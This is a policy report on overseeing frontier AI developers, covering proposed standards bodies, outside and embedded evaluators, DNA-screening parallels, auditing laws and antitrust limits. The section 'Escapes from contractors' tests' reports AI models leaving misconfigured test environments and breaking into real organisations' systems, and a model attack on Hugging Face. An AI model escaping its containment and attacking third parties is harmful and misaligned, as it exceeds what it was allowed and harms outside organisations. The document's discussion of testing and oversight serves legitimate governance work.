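2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private testers examine models, and can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Developers admit them and give them access similar to an employee's.
4. **Speed limits.** A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors.
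5. **Pacing.** A regulator can block the training or deployment of a model above certain levels of capability if its safeguards have not kept up.

This would close the gap in Hassabis's plan, because the law would cover models that never leave the company. It would also come closest to giving an AI inspectorate the kind of backing INPO has from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a public authority that can shut the work down.

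The waiting period is the most original part. Amodei fears full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one with little human involvement. A fixed wait would matter more as this process sped up. For example, if each new model could help produce the next in 30 days, a 90-day wait between generations would cut the number of generations from about twelve a year to three. If each generation took a year to build, the same wait would slow progress by only a fifth. These figures assume that no useful work happens during the wait, which is unrealistic because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

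Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which would still allow about eight generations a year in the 30-day example. It has also delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It says no security incident caused the delay. It is moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación.

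Amodei thinks such examples spread. When recruits say they joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few of these messages. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but suspects some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also thinks even the best practice in the industry is "woefully inadequate", in which case copying it would not help enough.

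Amodei does not think voluntary steps are enough. According to InfoCom, he welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its commitments. That is also a good reason not to rely on the Standards Authority his company is helping to create. He wants the federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they followed the rules.

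### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes a limit on how far AI may surpass people. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and they ask other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

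The authors also argue that careful training cannot remove this danger completely. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes their view that even a perfectly aligned AI (one that reliably does what people intend) might be uncontrollable if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". Hassabis's tests could miss this danger because they look for particular dangerous abilities and signs of deception.

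The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing models using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with a lower score meaning better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5.

Calculating perplexity takes little compute, but developers could not compare their current scores directly, because the scores depend on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. If the first scores 5, the second scores 5^(200/250), or about 3.6, and looks more capable than it is. Developers could solve this by measuring prediction per character. They would also need a text that none of the models had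 seen in training. It would have to stay secret, and a standards body could keep it. Perplexity would still not measure what a model gains from better tools or more time to reason.

OpenAI says less about who would enforce the limits. It acknowledges that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Such judgement is most valuable from someone with nothing to gain from the next model. OpenAI also has an interest in shared rules. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September and cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. That complaint is reasonable, but it also suggests that OpenAI may not want to pause alone again.

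### Cartel, capture and China

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote on 13 September that the dominant American developers were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. According to The Straits Times, his objection is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Hassabis's plan partly addresses his objection. It exempts models below the frontier, puts open-source representatives on the board and lets any organisation qualify as a Frontier Lab. But a smaller company that reached the frontier would have to follow rules its largest competitors had helped write. The objection becomes stronger if the three companies start the Standards Authority by themselves. They could address it by giving smaller developers seats on the board and publishing draft rules for comment, as FINRA must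 do through the SEC. They would also have to keep agreements to slow down separate from anything involving prices or customers.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, made a related accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He meant that a large company was exaggerating dangers to obtain rules that would hurt its smaller rivals. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies, including in California's SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply addresses the cost of the rules to start-ups. But capture usually means that regulators lose their independence from the companies they regulate, and his reply does less to show that they would keep it when those companies know far more about AI than they do.

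Mark Zuckerberg has reportedly advised against creating the standards body. In public he praised the accord, calling it a "significant positive step" that every major American lab had committed to controls and audits. Meta has an obvious reason to prefer the accord, since it lets Meta choose its own auditor, while under the Authority Meta might have to show unreleased models to a body that its rivals had designed. That concern is fair, but strict secrecy rules and permanent staff would reduce it. The case for a common body is that if six companies choose their own auditors, they could each be held to a different standard of what is safe enough.

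Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and argues that strict rules could let China catch up. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia signed the accord, said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". Amodei's answer to Trump is to slow China down too, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. He thinks this would keep American companies far enough ahead to work more carefully. The plan depends on export controls working for several years, and it gives Chinese leaders little reason to join an international body that the United States starts. Trump's position is not entirely consistent, because his administration stopped Anthropic's release in June without waiting for the industry to police itself.

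Other critics think these plans trust the industry too much. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants strong legal liability and regulation, and changes to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning when it called for a slower pace. A leading company may gain from a slowdown that preserves its position.

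Amodei's November proposal is a better answer to Gomez and Sacks than the Standards Authority, because it would give a public regulator the power to stop his own company. They could still object that Anthropic had influenced the rules, but that objection would be weaker if legislators set the thresholds in public and applied them to Anthropic first.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Members | Access | Power to stop a release | Funding | Status in early December 2026 |
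|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers whose models reach its benchmarks | Models up to 30 days before release | None at first; later, models must pass to enter the US market | Mostly industry | Federal version reportedly stalled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | OpenAI has confirmed joint work; reported launch by early 2027 |
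| White House accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Each company's chosen auditor | None for the auditor | Each company hires its own auditor | Signed; first deadline is 31 December |
| Scientists' letter | An international body | Failures reported to a registry | None requested | Not among its three requests | Open letter |
| Amodei's law | Frontier developers in the US | Official or licensed testers and embedded evaluators, including for internal models | A regulator could block training or release | Not among its five principles | Outline for Congress; Anthropic is trying parts of it |
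| OpenAI's limits | Leading developers that accept them | Shared measures, including perplexity | Developers would hold back at each threshold; no enforcer named | Not settled | Proposal |

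## Hiring outside firms to test and contain

The six companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026, but there are few to choose from. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted the shortage in June, when it analysed OpenAI's proposed federal framework. OpenAI had explained in detail how federal law should override state laws, but said much less about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessments. The institute concluded that most of what such a regime needs to work does not exist yet.

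### Safety companies that may not build AI

One suggestion is for governments to found the missing assessors. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks them to pay for companies that work only on safeguards for AGI and may not develop AGI themselves. These companies would:

- build secure environments for testing a model without access to the real world;
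- design tripwires that isolate a model or shut it down when it behaves dangerously;
- develop tools that let people inspect a model's reasoning;
- attack models to find hidden weaknesses;
- certify models before their developers may release them;
- keep auditing models afterwards, because their behaviour may change.

The case for the ban on development is that a company with no product to launch would not gain from passing a bad model. A charter like a central bank's would protect the company from day-to-day politics. Rival countries might also trust it more, and it could share its methods with them without handing over the code of any AI system. The proposal puts private AI investment in the United States at $109.1 billion in 2024, and public and charitable spending on safety research at no more than the low hundreds of millions. Even $300 million would be less than 0.3% of that private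 investment.

The list of jobs creates a new conflict of interest, though, because a company that designs a safeguard and then certifies models that use it is assessing its own work. Governments could avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate companies.

Access is harder, because a company that is barred from building advanced AI can study it only on someone else's computers. The proposal gives the safety companies authority to audit projects, order repairs and block unsafe releases, but it does not settle which records and internal models they could see, or what would happen to a developer that refused them access. It lists enforcement as a challenge and notes that enforcement requires legal authority. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, is more specific. It wants auditors who work for the government or are accredited by it, with the power to prohibit a release,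 and it wants the developer to prove that a system is suitable.

Public money alone does not make a tester independent either. The US government already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the center's security tests may be rigorous, but they are not independent of industry influence. A government that wants its country to win the AI race may also prefer a tester that finds nothing alarming.

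### Who tests now, and who pays them

METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, comes closest to the neutral tester in the proposal, although donors fund it. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2022 inside another nonprofit, and it has been a separate charity since December 2023. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It takes no payment for assessing risks, though developers give it model access and tokens, the units they use to measure model use (METR's *Featured Research*). It also doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its donation page on Every.org (*METR*).

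Some evidence suggests that this independence is real. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its automated research posed little risk and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case rested on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely worded questions. Anthropic still invited METR back. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

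Irregular is an ordinary company, founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs by two Israeli entrepreneurs. In 2025 it announced $80 million from investors led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint. It builds simulated networks in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can test how well their models attack computers. Irregular can earn money from this service without waiting for donors, and its investors can pay for expensive facilities. But it has only a few possible large clients, so losing one would hurt the business, and its investors expect it to grow.

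The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is developing a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be to estimate whether an AI agent's next action could cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high. LawZero can do this research without access to anyone's secrets, but a developer would have to install the result. The research also requires building capable AI, so a strict version of the ban on development would stop one of the more original safety projects.

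Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026. It works on standards for auditing frontier AI developers and leaves the audits to others. This division is sensible because an auditor that writes its own standard can make it as lenient as its clients want.

### Escapes from contractors' tests

Testing a model for a dangerous ability can be dangerous. In cybersecurity research, evaluators sometimes reduce or remove the controls that normally stop a model from writing malicious software, as Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* explains. Safety then depends mostly on isolating the model.

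On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to contain three of its models, which left tests run with Irregular and broke into three real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. The public learned of the earliest test at least three months after it happened. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic probably found the breaches by searching its old tests for similar incidents.

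Responsibility for the test environment appears to have been shared, since Anthropic both strengthened its own testing infrastructure and imposed new requirements on outside organisations that run high-risk tests. A client cannot leave isolation entirely to a contractor, because the client decides which model to send and which of its safeguards to switch off. The contractor should still be able to show, before a test starts, that the test has no route to the internet.

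The failure also led Anthropic to temporarily stop all external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. METR (2026) wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

METR has also had more familiar security problems. In March attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits, and in May someone probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Giving an unreleased model to an outside tester creates another place where thieves could try to steal it.

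### Evaluators inside the developers

Bringing testers into the developer's offices reduces the number of copies and lets the testers see much more. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and also made promises about publication: Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

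In private negotiations, the companies offered less generous terms. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. One of the two people said the companies had discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible with some evaluators.

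Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it could comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports and said its practice was to redact confidential information. But Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but they are a problem here because the facts a developer most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, often bear on whether the model is safe.

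Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced terms much closer to the September promise. Six METR employees now have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. To reduce the risk of leaks, METR keeps the team separate from its other staff (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). A month later, OpenAI signed its own agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which looks for deception by models) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). thezvi reproduces Apollo's terms.

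| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first of three tiers) | One narrow subject, the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
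| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it would make it hard to publish a warning like the one two employees reportedly sent their executives months before the Hugging Face breach. thezvi reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

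Readers may also have very little evidence to check, even when an outside firm has the right to publish its findings. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

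Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details would have shown other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from everybody. Anthropic could show the full version, under a duty of secrecy, to a second evaluator or a government agency, which could then publish whether it agreed with METR.

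### How sellers of DNA check their customers

Companies that make DNA to order began screening for danger long before AI developers did. Researchers send them a genetic sequence and receive the physical molecule by post. Nearly all orders are harmless, but a few could help somebody build a dangerous virus.

Several leading sellers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009. Its members agree to compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens and to check that the customer is a legitimate user. If the software finds a match, an expert decides whether to ask questions or refuse the order. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but a government can't judge from this figure how well each member does the checks.

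Two nonprofits supply screening tools to any seller, whether or not it belongs to the consortium. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), in Geneva, offers free software that a seller can run on its own computers. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, runs a free service that checks orders in encrypted form, so neither the seller's customer designs nor SecureDNA's full list of hazards has to be revealed. AI evaluators would benefit from something similar, but judging whether a developer is careful is a far broader task than matching a sequence to a list.

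In the best-known test of compliance, in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 sellers. Thirty-six sent them, including members of the consortium. The sellers were not vigilant enough, though the pieces were harmless on their own and the sales appear to have been legal. Kevin Esvelt, who led the research group, also helped found SecureDNA, so he has an interest in showing that other screening is weak, but a result of 36 out of 38 is hard to interpret any other way.

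Screening also has to keep up with the technology. Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers patched it, but it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Undheim reviewed about 200 publications on the subject in *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (2024) and expects early-warning systems to need constant change. That is difficult for an association that has to agree each new standard with its members.

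Sellers that do not screen orders matter more than their market share suggests. Even if they have only 20% of the market, a dangerous buyer can choose to order from them. If every seller screened but did not share its refusals, a buyer refused by one could still try another. Suppose each seller independently catches 95% of dangerous orders and a buyer tries 20 sellers. The chance that at least one ships the order is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the first seller to refuse warned the rest, the buyer would have to succeed on the first try, and the chance would fall to about 5%.

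Some sellers don't join even when the tools are free, because they still have to pay experts to review the matches and may lose customers who don't want to wait. Outside testing of AI can also depend on voluntary participation. METR can examine the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their makers' help because anyone can download them, but it can look inside a closed developer only if that developer agrees.

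### Terms that protect a tester

Developers currently choose nearly all their own evaluators. Anthropic also pays Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. When it named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, Anthropic admitted that this is not how evaluation should work (Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). In an October post, Anthropic set the standard that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially.

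An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for changing who chooses the auditor. Factories there used to pick and pay the firms that measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator, which assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show that random assignment alone would have been enough.

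A standards body for AI could keep a list of qualified testers and choose one for each developer. Because the list would be so short, the body would have to let a developer reject a tester that also worked for a rival or was partly owned by one. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI has now let Goodfire study its models.

On publication, the contract should assume that the tester may publish and make the developer justify each exception. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September that asked for evaluators to have control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A founder can turn this into a few clauses:

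- The developer has a fixed number of days to request redactions, and silence counts as consent.
- It may redact only listed kinds of information, such as training methods or material that would help an attacker.
- The tester may say what kind of evidence is missing and how much its conclusions depend on it.
- An agreed third party receives the full report.
- Employees may speak to the tester in private, and the developer may not punish them for it.

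The right to end the contract affects a report even when nobody exercises it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access. METR and Redwood Research said of the Hugging Face inquiry that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They had planned two days at OpenAI, needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They still stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

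Financial auditing has a disclosure rule worth copying. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements, and the departing auditor must write a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. No law requires this when an AI developer changes its safety testers, but a contract could. The contract could also run for a fixed term of two or three years, so that the developer could not dismiss a tester over one unwelcome report. If the developer cancelled early, the contract could let the tester publish a final report.

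Liability should depend on who controls what. If a contractor builds the test environment and a model gets out through a mistake in it, the contractor should pay for the damage up to its insurance limit, because it would otherwise have less reason to be careful. But a small nonprofit could not compensate three companies for a serious break-in, and unlimited liability would drive away the testers with the least money. The developer should therefore pay for damage above that limit, and for any damage that results from sending a more dangerous model than it had described. It should also promise not to sue the tester over an honest finding, and to cover the tester's legal costs if somebody else does.

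The contract should also require the developer and the tester each to warn anyone their test may have harmed within a stated time, such as 24 hours, without needing the other's permission. In the tests with Irregular, the organisations that the models broke into had not agreed to anything and had no contract to rely on.

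## Giving a private body lawful power over others

A contract protects a tester only from developers that have signed it. An organisation that wants to restrain a whole industry also has to plan for developers that refuse to sign. Its power over them could come, roughly from weakest to strongest, from a members' contract, from insurers or customers, from a government that recognises its auditors, from an agency that delegates work to it, or from a statute that makes it part of the state.

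### Contracts, insurers and customers

Members of an association can promise one another to admit inspectors and to wait for approval before a release. If a member breaks the promise, the others can sue, and a court may order that member to comply. But a member can resign on whatever terms the contract allows, and the contract doesn't bind a developer that never joined. Founders can make leaving harder by requiring a year's notice and a large deposit.

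The deposit would have to be very large. If a new model would earn a developer an extra $2 billion a month, a developer that released it without approval and lost a $500 million deposit would earn the money back in about a week. American courts also refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that far exceeds any reasonable estimate of the other party's loss, and most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on the public, not on the other party to the contract.

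Insurers and customers can put pressure on a company that has not joined any oversight body. In shipping, private classification societies such as Lloyd's Register inspect hulls and machinery. An owner may refuse inspection, but will then struggle to insure the ship or find anyone willing to load cargo onto it. American nuclear utilities face similar pressure because their mutual insurer considers INPO's grades.

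AI insurers have much less influence, because they can attach conditions only to the policies they sell. No general rule requires developers to buy cover for a catastrophe, and before its listing, Anthropic warned investors about a possible catastrophic incident that it could not insure against.

If large customers insisted on an audit, a developer that refused would lose their business but could keep training models. Losing even a very large customer may matter little. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and nine months later the company completed a record share sale.

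### When rivals agree to slow down

Antitrust law limits what companies may do together, even for a good cause. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. For most others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. If three leading developers agreed to hold back their next models for six months as a safety measure, a customer could argue that they were limiting output. Anyone who wins a private antitrust suit can collect three times their losses, and executives can go to prison in criminal cases.

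Safety is a weaker defence than developers might expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not defend itself by saying that competition was harmful. The argument that racing makes AI unsafe is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument. Developers would find it much easier to defend an agreement to use the same test for a specific danger than an agreement to delay.

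Rivals can also break the law by jointly refusing to deal with someone. A standards body might, for example, ask cloud companies to stop renting computers to a developer that had failed its tests. The New York Stock Exchange similarly made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker, without giving him reasons or a hearing. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that this left the exchange open to an antitrust claim. A body that plans to use boycotts needs at least fair procedures.

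Companies can use standards to exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring brought roughly 230 new members to a standards association's meeting to vote against plastic pipe. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity in 1988. The ruling matters for the three companies that plan the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which critics already accuse of forming a cartel. If they alone vote on standards that a smaller developer must meet, that developer will have a good reason to sue.

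Legislation would lower the antitrust risk most. Congress could exempt a defined kind of safety agreement, and one existing exemption might help. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement to hold back a product would be a much more unusual use, so developers should not rely on the section without a formal government finding.

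The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill drafted in the House of Representatives, contains a narrower protection. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the bill would extend the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 until 2035, so companies could keep sharing information about cyber threats without worrying about antitrust law. That could help a registry of AI escapes, but it would not cover a joint slowdown.

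Government supervision also helps, if officials actually do it. North Carolina gave its dental board legal powers, and the practising dentists who ran it used them to drive non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied the board antitrust immunity because no state official actively supervised it. An AI standards body would therefore need a public official who reads its decisions and can reverse them.

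Agency guidance is the easiest route. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department can later change its mind, and the letter does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by deciding alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model. It can also ask Congress to impose the same delay on everyone, since the law protects attempts to persuade the government. Privately asking its rivals to match the delay is riskier.

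### States that recognise auditors

A government can strengthen private inspectors by deciding who may act as inspectors, as California did in two laws enacted on 9 September 2026, or by making companies hire them, as Illinois did in a law enacted on 6 July.

| Law | Who approves whom | Duty on the developer | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, California | The state registers auditors from January 2029 | None | Nobody else may sell or conduct the audits it covers |
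| SB 813, California | The state designates expert auditors under rules due by January 2028 | None | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it |
| SB 315, Illinois | The developer chooses an auditor; the state does not license auditors | A yearly independent audit from January 2028 | Fines for breaking the rules |

AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. To join the register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its qualifications and methods. The state does not have to test whether the auditor is competent, and must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

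The conduct rules are stricter. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate systems they designed, and their staff may not discuss a job with the company during the audit. Each report must list any material gaps in the access or evidence the auditor had. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it after a warning and a chance to respond, and can refer the case to the attorney general. A developer can refuse an audit without breaking this law.

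SB 813 sets an optional, higher standard for auditors. The same state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI. They may charge market rates, but their pay must not depend on their findings. The agency can suspend an organization for conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity or false statements.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted law, includes a clause saying that nobody has to hire one of these organisations as a condition of developing or operating an AI system. A developer that does hire one gets only a modest benefit. If someone sues it over harm from its AI, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

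The original bill offered developers far more legal protection. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This would have brought auditors plenty of clients, but it would also have rewarded developers for choosing the most lenient auditor. Removing the presumption was probably right while nobody agrees on what a good audit is, but developers now have little legal reason to volunteer for one.

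The bill also requires standards working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These groups should be fairly safe under antitrust law because they advise a state agency that makes its own decisions. The engineers would still be safer not discussing launch dates.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes audits compulsory for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use over 10^26 operations to train a model. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but can make the auditor read documents on the premises and restrict note-taking.

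The developer writes its own safety framework, and the audit checks only whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on such frameworks. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but nobody has to decide whether the framework's thresholds are low enough. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency are entitled only to the redacted report, so the developer can keep its trade secrets from them too.

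Large developers must also send the emergency agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This duty covers the kind of model behind the Hugging Face breach only if the developer has recognised and assessed the risk.

A developer that refused to hire an auditor would break the law because it would have no audit report to publish. Only the attorney general could take it to court, and the Act gives no official the power to stop a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The fine for operating in Illinois without the required disclosure statement is $1,000 a day. Bad publicity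 would probably worry a developer more than either fine.

### What horse racing has to do with it

Congress could instead let a private body write rules and punish those who break them, with a federal agency in charge. FINRA already works this way. The constitutional limit on such arrangements, the private nondelegation doctrine, allows the government to use private help but requires it to keep control of public power. Judges disagree about how much control is enough, and the most important recent dispute is over the regulation of horse racing.

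In 2020, Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to make and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was supposed to oversee it. Horse owners and trainers sued, and in November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the law because the FTC could not control the rules. Congress then let the FTC cancel, change or add to them.

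That fixed the rule-making but not the enforcement. In 2024 the same court objected that the Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and seek injunctions "all without the [FTC's] say-so", as quoted in American Farriers Journal's *Fifth Circuit Court Again Rules HISA Unconstitutional*. The FTC could review a penalty afterwards, but the court thought that was too late.

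In 2025 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case, the Supreme Court had allowed a private company to help the Federal Communications Commission work out the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies, because the company only advised the commission, which made the decisions. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded that *Consumers' Research* did not affect the racing case and reissued its earlier decision.

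Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld the amended law in 2023. It reasoned that the FTC could use its control of the rules to control enforcement, for example by requiring the Authority to get permission first. The court considered the law again in December 2025, as State Bar of Michigan's *State of OK v. United States* (2026) notes. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's account of the litigation, says that the courts still disagree and that the Supreme Court will probably take up the matter.

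FINRA has faced a similar challenge from Alpine Securities, a small broker in Utah. FINRA accused Alpine of violating an earlier order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track case to expel it. Expulsion would have closed the business at once, before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the commission had been given a chance to review the expulsion. The court let the rest of FINRA's case continue, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

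The Alpine ruling was preliminary and limited to expulsion, so it left most of FINRA's work intact, but it is a warning for any private body that could block an AI release. Such a body would be safest if its decisions took effect only after a public official approved them. A developer might lose its lead during even a short block, and could argue that a review several months later was useless. The government would reply that a 30-day delay does not close a business. That distinction is fair, but founders would be unwise to build an organisation that depends on it.

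The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would restrict the body more. The body might need an agency's permission even to demand a developer's training records, or an agency might at least need the power to stop the investigation. A developer based in Texas could bring its challenge in that circuit.

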